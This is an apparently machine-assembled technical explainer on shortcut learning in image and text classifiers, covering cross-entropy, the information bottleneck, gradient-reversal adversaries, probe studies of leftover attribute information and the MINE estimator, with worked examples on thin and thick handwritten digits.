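# Training classifiers to keep label information and drop shortcut information with a mutual-information penalty

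## Shortcut features and the information measures used against them

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier bases its predictions on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The shortcut may be a hospital's mark on a medical scan or the grass behind a cow in a photograph. One family of remedies uses a training objective with two parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the true label, which makes the network's features informative about that label. The second penalizes mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between those features and a second set of features that carries the shortcut.

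*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together many seemingly unrelated failures. One was a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The paper also describes a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images easily classified new ones of the same kind, but did no better than chance when location no longer matched shape. Ordinary test data could not have exposed this, because a location rule and a shape rule give the same answers on it. Exposing a shortcut requires test data in which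 the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists "Clever Hans behaviour", "spurious correlation" and "confounder" as competing names for much the same problem, and makes a useful distinction between spurious correlations and shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a property of the data that links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what people want the model to do. For example, the background is the right feature to use when sorting birds by habitat. Statistics of the training data alone therefore can't identify the shortcut. In the basic version of the method, a person names the shortcut and annotates every training example with its value, called the shortcut label.

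### Digits and line thickness

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) built a small controlled case from Morpho-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits with thinned and thickened strokes. The task label $y$ records whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and the shortcut label $c$ records whether its lines are thin or thick. They subsampled the training images so that each label splits 50/50 and the two labels agree in 95% of cases, with most low digits thin and most high digits thick. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) reports 9,264 images in each of the two common label combinations and 488 in each of the two rare ones.

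Müller and Berens defend a 95% agreement as realistic by citing a widely used set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source and the negative ones from other hospitals.

The encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector, outputs only four numbers here. Two form the task branch $z_y$, from which a linear classifier predicts the digit class, and the other two form the shortcut branch $z_c$, from which a second linear classifier predicts thickness. Müller and colleagues test on data that resemble the training set, on a balanced set in which thickness and digit class are unrelated, and on an inverted set in which 95% of the images show combinations of thickness and digit class that were rare in training. The table compares the accuracy of two hypothetical rules with that of their network trained on cross-entropy alone.

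| Accuracy (%) | Like training | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule using thickness only | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Perfect rule using shape only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained network, no penalty | 98.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 |

The network must use much of the digit's shape, or it would have failed on the inverted set. But line thickness still affects its predictions and lowers its score by almost 19 points. Müller and Berens report the same ordering in AUROC, the probability (here in percent) that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one: 96 on the original test set, 95 on the balanced set and 88 on the inverted set. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only the task branch's features recovered line thickness for 80% of balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%. By contrast, the digit class could be recovered from the shortcut branch with only 52% accuracy,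 barely above chance.

The harm from the shortcut depends on the strength of the correlation. When Müller and Berens varied it, none of the remedies they tried on the digits gained much over ordinary training until agreement passed 85%. At 98%, the best of them gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC on the inverted set.

### Why ordinary training relies on thickness

A network learns the shortcut partly because thickness alone can remove most of the training loss. A classifier that assigns each digit class a probability of one half, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. One that uses only thickness, and assigns 95% to the class that usually goes with it, has a loss of 0.199. This removes over two thirds of the loss without the network learning anything about digit shape. On the inverted test set, the same classifier would have a loss of about 2.85, roughly four times that of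 the classifier that ignores the image.

This does not explain why the reliance persists. Shape determines the digit class in principle, so a network could drive its loss to zero without using thickness. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input equals the label exactly. Another, ten times larger in scale, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the remaining 298 are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss on the order of $10^{-9}$, but its accuracy was under 40% on test data with the correlation reversed.

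Puli and colleagues base their explanation on the margin, which measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When some linear rule separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the rule with the smallest weights that gives every example a set minimum margin. Because the shortcut input is large, a small weight on it is enough for the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label. The model then fits the remaining 10% through the noise inputs, in effect memorising them. They prove that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, this combination needs smaller weights than any rule that relies mainly on the perfect feature. Memorised noise doesn't help on new data, and test accuracy was about 30% where the shortcut misled and about 90% where it helped.

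The margin is probably not the only reason networks learn shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on clustered data and found that training fits the features of the largest clusters first. A shortcut shared by 95% of the examples creates such clusters. Its influence also remains after training if the examples within a cluster vary, and it can persist even under a loss designed to control the margin. Their experiments included the same split of digits, with colour or a corner patch in place of thickness. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on two-class coloured digits learned colour rapidly at the start, and that digit class became dominant only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias towards colour, and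 smaller training batches weakened it.

The proofs in all three papers rely on simplifications (linear models, or separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature), so the cause is less settled than the phenomenon. Under each account, low training loss is not evidence that a network has ignored the shortcut, and the objective needs another term that directly addresses the shortcut.

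### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

That further term needs a measure of how much the features reveal about thickness. Information theory supplies one in a few steps, which Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, sets out for students. The entropy of a variable $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y),$$

the average surprise at learning its value, or equally the uncertainty about it beforehand. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, which is one bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of zero.

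Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, after someone has seen $X$:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x).$$

A particular observation can leave an observer less certain than before, but on average observation never adds uncertainty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

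It roughly measures how far $P$ is from $Q$. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, but it is not a true distance because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

Mutual information then has two equivalent definitions:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = D(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X P_Y).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ can be defined as the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, or as the divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* starts from the divergence form, which also covers continuous variables such as a network's real-valued features.

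For the digits, the calculation takes one line. Digit class is evenly split, so $H(y) = \ln 2$. Once thickness is known, the digit class is the expected one with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, which leaves an uncertainty of $H(0.05) = -0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 = 0.199$ nats. Hence

$$I(y;c) = \ln 2 - H(0.05) = 0.693 - 0.199 = 0.495 \text{ nats},$$

computed before rounding, or 0.71 bits. This is also the drop in cross-entropy that the thickness-only classifier achieved. At 85% agreement the figure would be 0.27 nats and at 98% about 0.60. On the balanced test set it is zero. On the inverted set it is 0.495 again, because mutual information registers how tightly two variables go together and not in which direction. A classifier can therefore fail badly on new data in which the labels share exactly as much information as they did in training.

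One more result ties the features to the image. If an encoder computes $z$ from an image $x$ and from nothing else, then

$$I(c;z) \le I(c;x).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. No computation on $x$ can add information about $c$ that $x$ did not contain. In Scarlett's proof, knowing both $x$ and $z$ leaves as much uncertainty about $c$ as knowing $x$ alone, and knowing only $z$ cannot leave less. The inequality also applies at every later stage, so if the task branch carries zero information about thickness, no classifier applied to that branch can recover thickness, however complex it is. This guarantee is the main reason to use mutual information as a penalty, since a low score from one particular classifier would show only that this classifier had failed.

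### The objective and its three forms

In words, the encoder should make the task branch good for predicting the digit, make the shortcut branch good for predicting thickness, and keep the two branches as independent as possible. As a formula to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y;\,z_y) + \mathrm{CE}(c;\,z_c) + \lambda\, I(z_y;\,z_c).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(y; z_y)$ is the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts $y$ from $z_y$, and likewise for $c$. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly dependence is penalized, and at $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary training on two tasks. Müller and Berens average the two cross-entropies instead of adding them, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.

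Each term in the loss prevents a degenerate solution. With the penalty alone, the encoder could output the same constants for every image, since constants are independent of everything. Without the cross-entropy for $c$, it could keep the shortcut branch constant and encode thickness in the task branch, and the penalty would still be zero. The terms also conflict. Because the task and shortcut labels share 0.495 nats of information, two branches that predict them perfectly cannot be independent on the training data. Researchers examined this conflict closely from 2021 onwards.

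Methods that go by similar descriptions apply the penalty in different places.

- Between features and the shortcut label, $I(z;c)$. The network needs only one feature vector, and the penalty acts on whatever that vector reveals about thickness. Because $c$ has two values, the quantity lies between zero and $\ln 2$. An adversarial method that Müller and Berens include in their comparison pursues this aim indirectly, by making thickness hard for a second classifier to predict.
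- Between two learned branches, $I(z_y;z_c)$, as in the formula above. Both sides are continuous and both change during training. The quantity has no general upper limit: MIT OpenCourseWare gives the extreme case of a continuous variable paired with itself, where mutual information is infinite.
- Between the predictions of two classifiers, $I(\hat y;\hat c)$, where the hats mark predicted labels. Both classifiers may even predict the task label, in which case the penalty pushes them towards different evidence and requires no annotation of the shortcut.

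Predictions are functions of the branches, so by the data-processing inequality they can share no more information than the branches do. Two classifiers may therefore make independent predictions from features that still share information. Similarly, if the shortcut branch determines thickness, then $I(z_y;c)$ cannot exceed $I(z_y;z_c)$. Independence between the branches is thus the strictest of the three demands. It also rules out shared information unrelated to thickness, which may be more than the problem requires.

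### Why only the cross-entropy is easy to compute

The cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to each image's true label. Each image contributes separately, so the average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole distribution. Standard software can differentiate this batch average with respect to the network's weights.

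Mutual information between the branches is an average too, but of

$$\ln \frac{p(z_y, z_c)}{p(z_y)\,p(z_c)},$$

and the network does not output these densities. It outputs the features of one image at a time, while the densities describe how common such features are across all images. For two binary labels, counting images in a two-by-two table is enough. For the four features in the digit example, ten intervals per feature already make 10,000 cells for 19,504 training images, or about two images per cell, and many networks have hundreds of features. Each update of the encoder also moves the features, so the counting would have to start afresh.

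Mutual information has exact formulas in special cases. Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ share $\tfrac12 \ln \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$ nats, but ordinary training does not keep a network's features Gaussian. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) calls estimation for high-dimensional data "challenging and often intractable" without assumptions about the distribution. The paper only tracks a related quantity during training, the information that features carry about the input, and even for that it uses the theory of infinitely wide networks and an upper bound. Using mutual information as a penalty is harder because the estimate must also supply a usable gradient at every step. The estimate therefore usually comes from a second neural network trained alongside the classifier, most often by Mutual Information Neural Estimation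 (MINE), a method from 2018.

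## Before 2018: cross-entropy as label information and adversaries as the penalty

The first term of the objective needs no separate estimator, because a classifier's cross-entropy already bounds how much its features reveal about the label. Let $q(y\mid z)$ be the probabilities that a classifier gives to the labels after seeing features $z$, and $p(y\mid z)$ the true label frequencies among examples with those features. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

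$$\mathrm{CE}(q) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\ln q(y\mid z)] = H(y\mid z) + \mathbb{E}\,[D(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z))].$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains however good the classifier is. The second is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones, which is never negative. Since $I(z;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid z)$, it follows that

$$I(z;y) \ge H(y) - \mathrm{CE}(q),$$

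and the gap between the two sides is exactly that average divergence.

Barber and Agakov derived this bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) for noisy channels, where a receiver must reconstruct a message from a distorted signal. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder with the decoder $q$ fixed and improving $q$ with the encoder fixed. Ordinary classifier training updates both together by gradient descent. $H(y)$ depends only on the data, so every reduction in cross-entropy raises a lower bound on label information.

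For the thickness-only classifier in the digit example, the bound equals the 0.495 nats that thickness and digit class share, because the 95% probability it assigns to the usual class is the true frequency. An overconfident classifier that assigns 99% to the same class has a cross-entropy of 0.240, so its bound drops to 0.453 although the feature is unchanged. On the inverted test set, the first classifier's cross-entropy is 2.85, which gives a bound of about −2.16. This bound is valid but uninformative, because mutual information is never negative.

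The inequality concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, not the loss on the training examples. If we judged the noise-memorising linear model of Puli and colleagues by its training loss, its features would seem to carry all the label information. A reliable estimate of how much they carry requires held-out data.

### The information bottleneck

Low cross-entropy shows that the features contain label information, but puts no limit on what else they contain. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed such a limit. They wanted to compress a signal while keeping its relevant part, and the existing theory of lossy compression required someone to specify in advance which distortions matter. Their alternative was to define relevance through a second variable. For a speech recording, that variable could be the transcript or the speaker's identity,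 and each choice makes different features relevant. The encoder then minimises

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

At $\beta = 0$ it maps every input to the same code, and as $\beta$ grows it preserves ever finer detail. Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the optimal encoder:

$$p(z\mid x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z))\big).$$

Two inputs with the same label probabilities are therefore treated the same, even if they differ in other ways. Computing the solution requires iterating over explicit probability tables, which is infeasible for images.

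Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the idea trainable in a neural network. Their encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each input and draws $z$ from the corresponding Gaussian. The noise matters, because without it a continuous $z$ could carry unlimited information about $x$. They write $z$ as a fixed function of the network's outputs and an independent random number, so that gradients can pass through the sampling step. The training loss, to be minimised, is

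$$\mathrm{CE}(y;z) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,[D(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))],$$

where $r(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution, in their experiments a standard Gaussian. (Here $\beta$ multiplies the compression term, so a large value means more compression, the reverse of the 1999 convention.) The cross-entropy comes from the Barber–Agakov bound. The second term is an upper bound on $I(x;z)$, since using $r(z)$ in place of the true distribution of codes can only increase the average divergence. Both bounds therefore point the right way: training pushes up a floor under the information it should increase, and pushes down a ceiling over the information it should reduce.

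On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method cut test error from 1.38% to 1.13%. On ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues trained on features from an existing network, which scored 80.4% without a bottleneck. They reached 80.12% accuracy with roughly 45 bits of information per image, compared with 78.87% and over 10,000 bits when $\beta$ was zero, so large amounts of detail were evidently unnecessary for the task. The MINE paper later repeated the MNIST experiment with its own estimator.

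### Why compression can keep the shortcut

Alemi and colleagues' method discovers irrelevant detail automatically, which they present as an advantage over an earlier method in which the user must specify what to ignore. Automatic discovery is a weakness when the data contain shortcuts, because the training labels define what counts as relevant and the shortcut predicts the label in the training data.

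The formula for the optimal encoder implies that compression removes line thickness only when the shape already determines the label. A clearly written 3 belongs to the low class whether its lines are thin or thick, so both versions have the same label probabilities and an ideal bottleneck would discard their thickness. But suppose the shape of a scrawl could equally be a 4 or a 9. In the training data, its thickness shifts the odds to 95:5, so an encoder that preserves all the label information has to keep the thickness.

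In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied a related failure that arises even when the label probabilities for each input stay the same. They compared the most compressed features that keep all the label information in biased data with those learned from an ideal dataset covering every combination of object and background. The two sets of features agree if the biased data include every possible input, however rarely, but if some inputs are missing, such as cows in deserts, the features learned from the biased data may include the background. Zhou and colleagues consider missing inputs normal because real datasets are finite.

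A shortcut can also take fewer bits to encode than the intended feature. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example where the intended feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and its sign determines the label. A spurious feature takes only two values in each training environment and also predicts the label perfectly there. Keeping the intended feature takes $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits and keeping the spurious one takes 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects the spurious feature. When the test environment reverses the spurious feature's sign, the classifier gets every example wrong. The example relies on a linear encoder. A nonlinear encoder could reduce the six values to their sign, which also takes 1 bit, but the compression penalty would then be the same for both features and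 still would not protect against the shortcut.

The bottleneck counts the information in the features and ignores how hard they are to compute. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead count the bits needed to describe the classifier itself, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on the training labels. A simple rule has a low fixed cost but a higher cost per example. The shape rule becomes the cheaper description only when the number of examples exceeds

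$$N = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the shape rule}}{\text{bits saved per example}}.$$

When thickness agrees with the label on 95% of images, a perfect shape rule saves 0.286 bits per image over thickness alone. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the savings would make up for them after about 3,500 images.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, estimating the complexity of each rule from the excess loss that a network accumulates while learning it. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt switch. In a second set of experiments, they added small watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn, and networks with enough data switched from digit shape to the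 watermarks. Neither compression nor a larger dataset reliably removes a shortcut, so the remaining option is to specify the shortcut and penalize information about it directly.

### Gradient reversal, step by step

The standard way to do this before 2018 came from domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labelled images of one kind (the source domain) and must work on unlabelled images of another kind (the target domain). Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted features that predict the label but not the domain. They attached two classifiers to one encoder: a label predictor and a domain classifier, which later work usually calls the adversary. For a known shortcut, $c$ replaces the domain. One training step runs as follows.

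1. The encoder turns a batch of images into features. Ganin and Lempitsky took half of each batch of 128 from the source domain and half from the target domain.
2. The label predictor computes its loss $L_y$ on the source images, and the adversary computes its loss $L_d$ on all of them.
3. Each classifier updates its own weights to reduce its own loss.
4. The adversary's gradient passes back to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass.

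With learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's weights $\theta$ therefore change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ makes the encoder change its features to increase the adversary's loss, while the adversary adapts to reduce it. If the sign were positive, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. Training searches for a saddle point, and no single quantity falls steadily during the process.

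Early in training the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1, reaching 0.99 halfway through. In the longer *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and $\lambda$ weights the adversary's loss instead. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but in the later version a small $\lambda$ also slows the adversary's learning.

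The method often worked well. With labels only for plain digits, it raised accuracy on digits blended into colour photographs from 57.5% to 81.5%, while training on labelled blended digits gave 98.9%. With labels only for synthetic traffic signs, it raised accuracy on real ones from 74.0% to 88.7%. But it gave no improvement from plain digits to photographed house numbers, a much larger change in appearance. These scores measure performance in the new domain, not how much information about the domain the features still held.

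### The adversary as an estimate of mutual information

The Barber–Agakov bound applies to the adversary just as it does to the label classifier. If $r(c\mid z)$ is the adversary's prediction of the shortcut label, then

$$I(z;c) \ge H(c) - \mathrm{CE}(r).$$

The data fix $H(c)$, so when gradient reversal raises the adversary's cross-entropy, it lowers the right-hand side. Adversarial removal was therefore already minimising an estimate of mutual information. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made this connection explicit in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* and pointed out a flaw in adversarial removal, that the adversary gives no upper bound on the mutual information.

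For the label term, a loose bound does little harm, because the true information can only be higher than the estimate. For the penalty, a loose bound is dangerous because the encoder can keep shortcut information that the estimate misses. If the shortcut label $c$ is balanced and the adversary outputs 50:50 for every example, its cross-entropy is $\ln 2$ and the estimate is zero, but the true information could be anything from zero to $\ln 2$. The encoder can lower the estimate by removing information about $c$ or by rearranging it into a form from which the current adversary predicts $c$ poorly, and the gradient does not distinguish between the two.

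Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained text encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. Each attribute was balanced and unrelated to the task, so guessing would score 50%. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe, a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data.

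In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, so the training appeared to have succeeded completely. But the probe still recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other pairings gave similar results, with the adversary near 50% in every case.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary (%) | Probe accuracy after adversarial training (%) | Task accuracy, before → after (%) |
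|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

The adversary removed some information, especially about race. The remainder may be small. For a balanced attribute, 56% accuracy implies at least about 0.007 nats of information and 63.1% at least about 0.035, out of a possible 0.693, though a better probe might recover more. Judged by the adversary's own score, no information remained. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that this score "cannot be trusted" without a check by a separately trained classifier.

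Strengthening the adversary helped only in some settings. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of $\lambda$, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment experiment from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. They also ruled out simple overfitting, because probes trained on one part of the adversary's training data recovered the attributes from the rest with 58% to 64% accuracy.

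Their unbalanced version of the sentiment data, in which race correlated with the label, is closer to a shortcut problem. They trained and tested the probes on balanced data so that a probe could not predict race from sentiment alone. Probe accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Larger adversaries were less effective than the standard one, leaving probe accuracy at 64% to 69%. Five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Part of that fall may reflect the loss of race as a cue, which did predict sentiment in those data.

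### An upper bound without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues attribute such failures to adversaries that never reach the best possible prediction of $c$, and so pass poor gradients to the encoder. Their alternative starts from a different decomposition. Because the encoder sees only $x$, its features can hold information about $c$ only through $x$, and therefore

$$I(z;c) = I(z;x) - I(z;x\mid c).$$

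The information about the shortcut is all the information about the input, minus the part that would still be new to someone who already knew $c$. A decoder $g(x\mid z,c)$ that reconstructs the input from the features and the shortcut label then gives

$$I(z;c) \le I(z;x) - H(x\mid c) - \mathbb{E}\,[\ln g(x\mid z,c)].$$

This derivation uses the non-negativity of KL divergence, as the Barber–Agakov bound does, but the conditional entropy now enters with a plus sign, so the result is an upper bound. $H(x\mid c)$ is constant and does not affect training. The remaining terms compress the features and reward accurate reconstruction. Since the decoder already receives thickness as an input, storing it in $z$ increases the compression penalty without improving the reconstruction.

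For classification, Moyer and colleagues added this penalty to the variational information bottleneck. They approximated the compression term by comparing the Gaussian codes of every pair of examples in a batch. They tested the method on 45,222 US census records, with gender as the attribute to remove. A probe predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy from their features, compared with 88.8% for an adversarial method and 88.2% for an earlier variational one. Task accuracy was 84.2% for both their method and the earlier variational one, and 83.1% for the adversarial method. On a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, they judged the methods roughly equivalent.

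The improvement on the census data is substantial, but always guessing the more common gender would have scored 67.5%, so a good deal of information remained. Training limits the leak only as far as it can lower the upper bound, and because the constant $H(x\mid c)$ is unknown, the size of the remaining leak cannot be calculated from the loss. The method also requires a decoder that models the entire input, and poor reconstruction loosens the bound, which is a more serious problem for medical images than for rows of census data.

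Neither method directly provides the penalty between two learned branches, $I(z_y;z_c)$. The adversary's bound works because the entropy of a fixed shortcut label is constant. With the shortcut branch in its place, the bound becomes

$$I(z_y;z_c) \ge H(z_c) + \mathbb{E}\,[\ln q(z_c\mid z_y)],$$

and $H(z_c)$ changes with every update of the encoder. Estimating that entropy for continuous features is about as hard as the original problem. MINE avoids it by comparing matched pairs of features with shuffled ones.

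## 2018: estimating mutual information with a neural network

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of the two branches' features with the distribution they would have if they were independent. Both densities are unknown, but both distributions are easy to sample. Each image gives a matched pair, made of its task features $z_y$ and its shortcut features $z_c$. Pairing one image's $z_y$ with the $z_c$ of another randomly chosen image gives a shuffled pair, which keeps the distribution of each feature but removes the dependence between them.

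Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, trained a network to distinguish matched pairs from shuffled ones and estimated mutual information from how well it did so. The network takes a pair and outputs a single number. They called it the statistics network, and later researchers often call it the critic. It needs only the features, not the task label or the shortcut label.

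### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Let $P$ be the distribution of matched pairs and $Q$ the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that $I(z_y;z_c) = D(P\,\|\,Q)$. MINE relies on a result that the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. For any function $T$ that assigns a number to each pair, provided both averages are finite,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}].$$

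Belghazi and colleagues give a short proof. Use $T$ to reweight the shuffled distribution, so that pairs with high scores become more common:

$$G(u) = \frac{Q(u)\,e^{T(u)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}].$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, so $G$ is a proper distribution. Rearranging the definition gives $T - \ln Z = \ln (G/Q)$, and the right-hand side of the bound is therefore $\mathbb{E}_P[\ln (G/Q)]$. Subtracting it from the divergence leaves

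$$D(P\,\|\,Q) - \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{G}{Q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{P}{Q} - \ln\frac{G}{Q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\ln\frac{P}{G}\right] = D(P\,\|\,G) \ge 0.$$

The gap is itself a KL divergence, as it was in the Barber–Agakov bound. It closes exactly when $G = P$, that is, when

$$T^*(u) = \ln\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)} + C$$

for some constant $C$. The best critic is thus the logarithm of how much more common a pair is among matched pairs than among shuffled ones. The constant makes no difference, because adding $C$ to every score adds $C$ to both terms of the bound and cancels.

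Both terms in this bound are averages over pairs that anyone with the features can sample. Unlike the adversary's bound, it does not contain the entropy $H(z_c)$. The unknown density ratio appears only as the function that the critic should learn.

### The best critic for digits and thickness

In the digit example the best critic can be written down exactly, if the pair consists of the two labels themselves instead of learned features. Digit class and thickness agree in 95% of matched pairs. They agree in only 50% of shuffled pairs, because each label splits evenly. Agreeing pairs are therefore $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$ times as common among matched pairs, and disagreeing pairs $0.05/0.50 = 0.1$ times as common. The best critic gives them scores of

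$$\ln 1.9 = 0.642 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln 0.1 = -2.303.$$

The first term of the bound is $0.95 \times 0.642 + 0.05 \times (-2.303) = 0.495$. The average of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs is $0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the second term is $\ln 1 = 0$. The bound is therefore 0.495 nats, which is the exact mutual information between the two labels. No other critic gives a higher value.

| Critic | Score, agreeing pairs | Score, disagreeing pairs | $\mathbb{E}_P[T]$ | $\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$ | Bound (nats) |
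|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Best, scores halved | 0.321 | −1.151 | 0.247 | −0.166 | 0.413 |
| Best | 0.642 | −2.303 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Best, plus 1 | 1.642 | −1.303 | 1.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
| Best, scores doubled | 1.284 | −4.605 | 0.989 | 0.593 | 0.396 |

Scores that are too moderate or too extreme lower the bound. A critic that outputs the same number for every pair gives a bound of exactly zero, even though the labels are strongly dependent. A zero from MINE can therefore mean either that the branches are independent or that the critic has not learned to distinguish the pairs. Elazar and Goldberg found the same ambiguity with adversaries.

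A critic is also specific to the distribution it was trained on. On the inverted test set, where the two labels are as dependent as in training, the best critic for the training data would give a bound of −2.16, because it assigns its lowest score to the most common pairs. When MINE is used as a penalty, the encoder keeps changing the distribution of the features, so the critic needs continual retraining.

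### The algorithm

For features that do not change, training the critic consists of four steps, repeated until the estimate levels off.

1. Draw a batch of $b$ images and compute their features, which gives $b$ matched pairs $(z_y^{(i)}, z_c^{(i)})$.
2. Shuffle the shortcut features within the batch. If $\pi$ is the random reordering, the shuffled pairs are $(z_y^{(i)}, z_c^{(\pi(i))})$.
3. Apply the critic to both sets of pairs and compute
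$$V = \frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b} T\big(z_y^{(i)}, z_c^{(i)}\big) - \ln\left(\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b} e^{\,T(z_y^{(i)},\, z_c^{(\pi(i))})}\right).$$
4. Move the critic's weights a small step in the direction that increases $V$.

This is gradient ascent, since the critic should make the lower bound as high as possible. The critic can be an ordinary network. For their experiment on handwritten digits, Belghazi and colleagues joined the two inputs into one vector and passed it through two hidden layers of 512 units to a single output, adding random noise at each layer.

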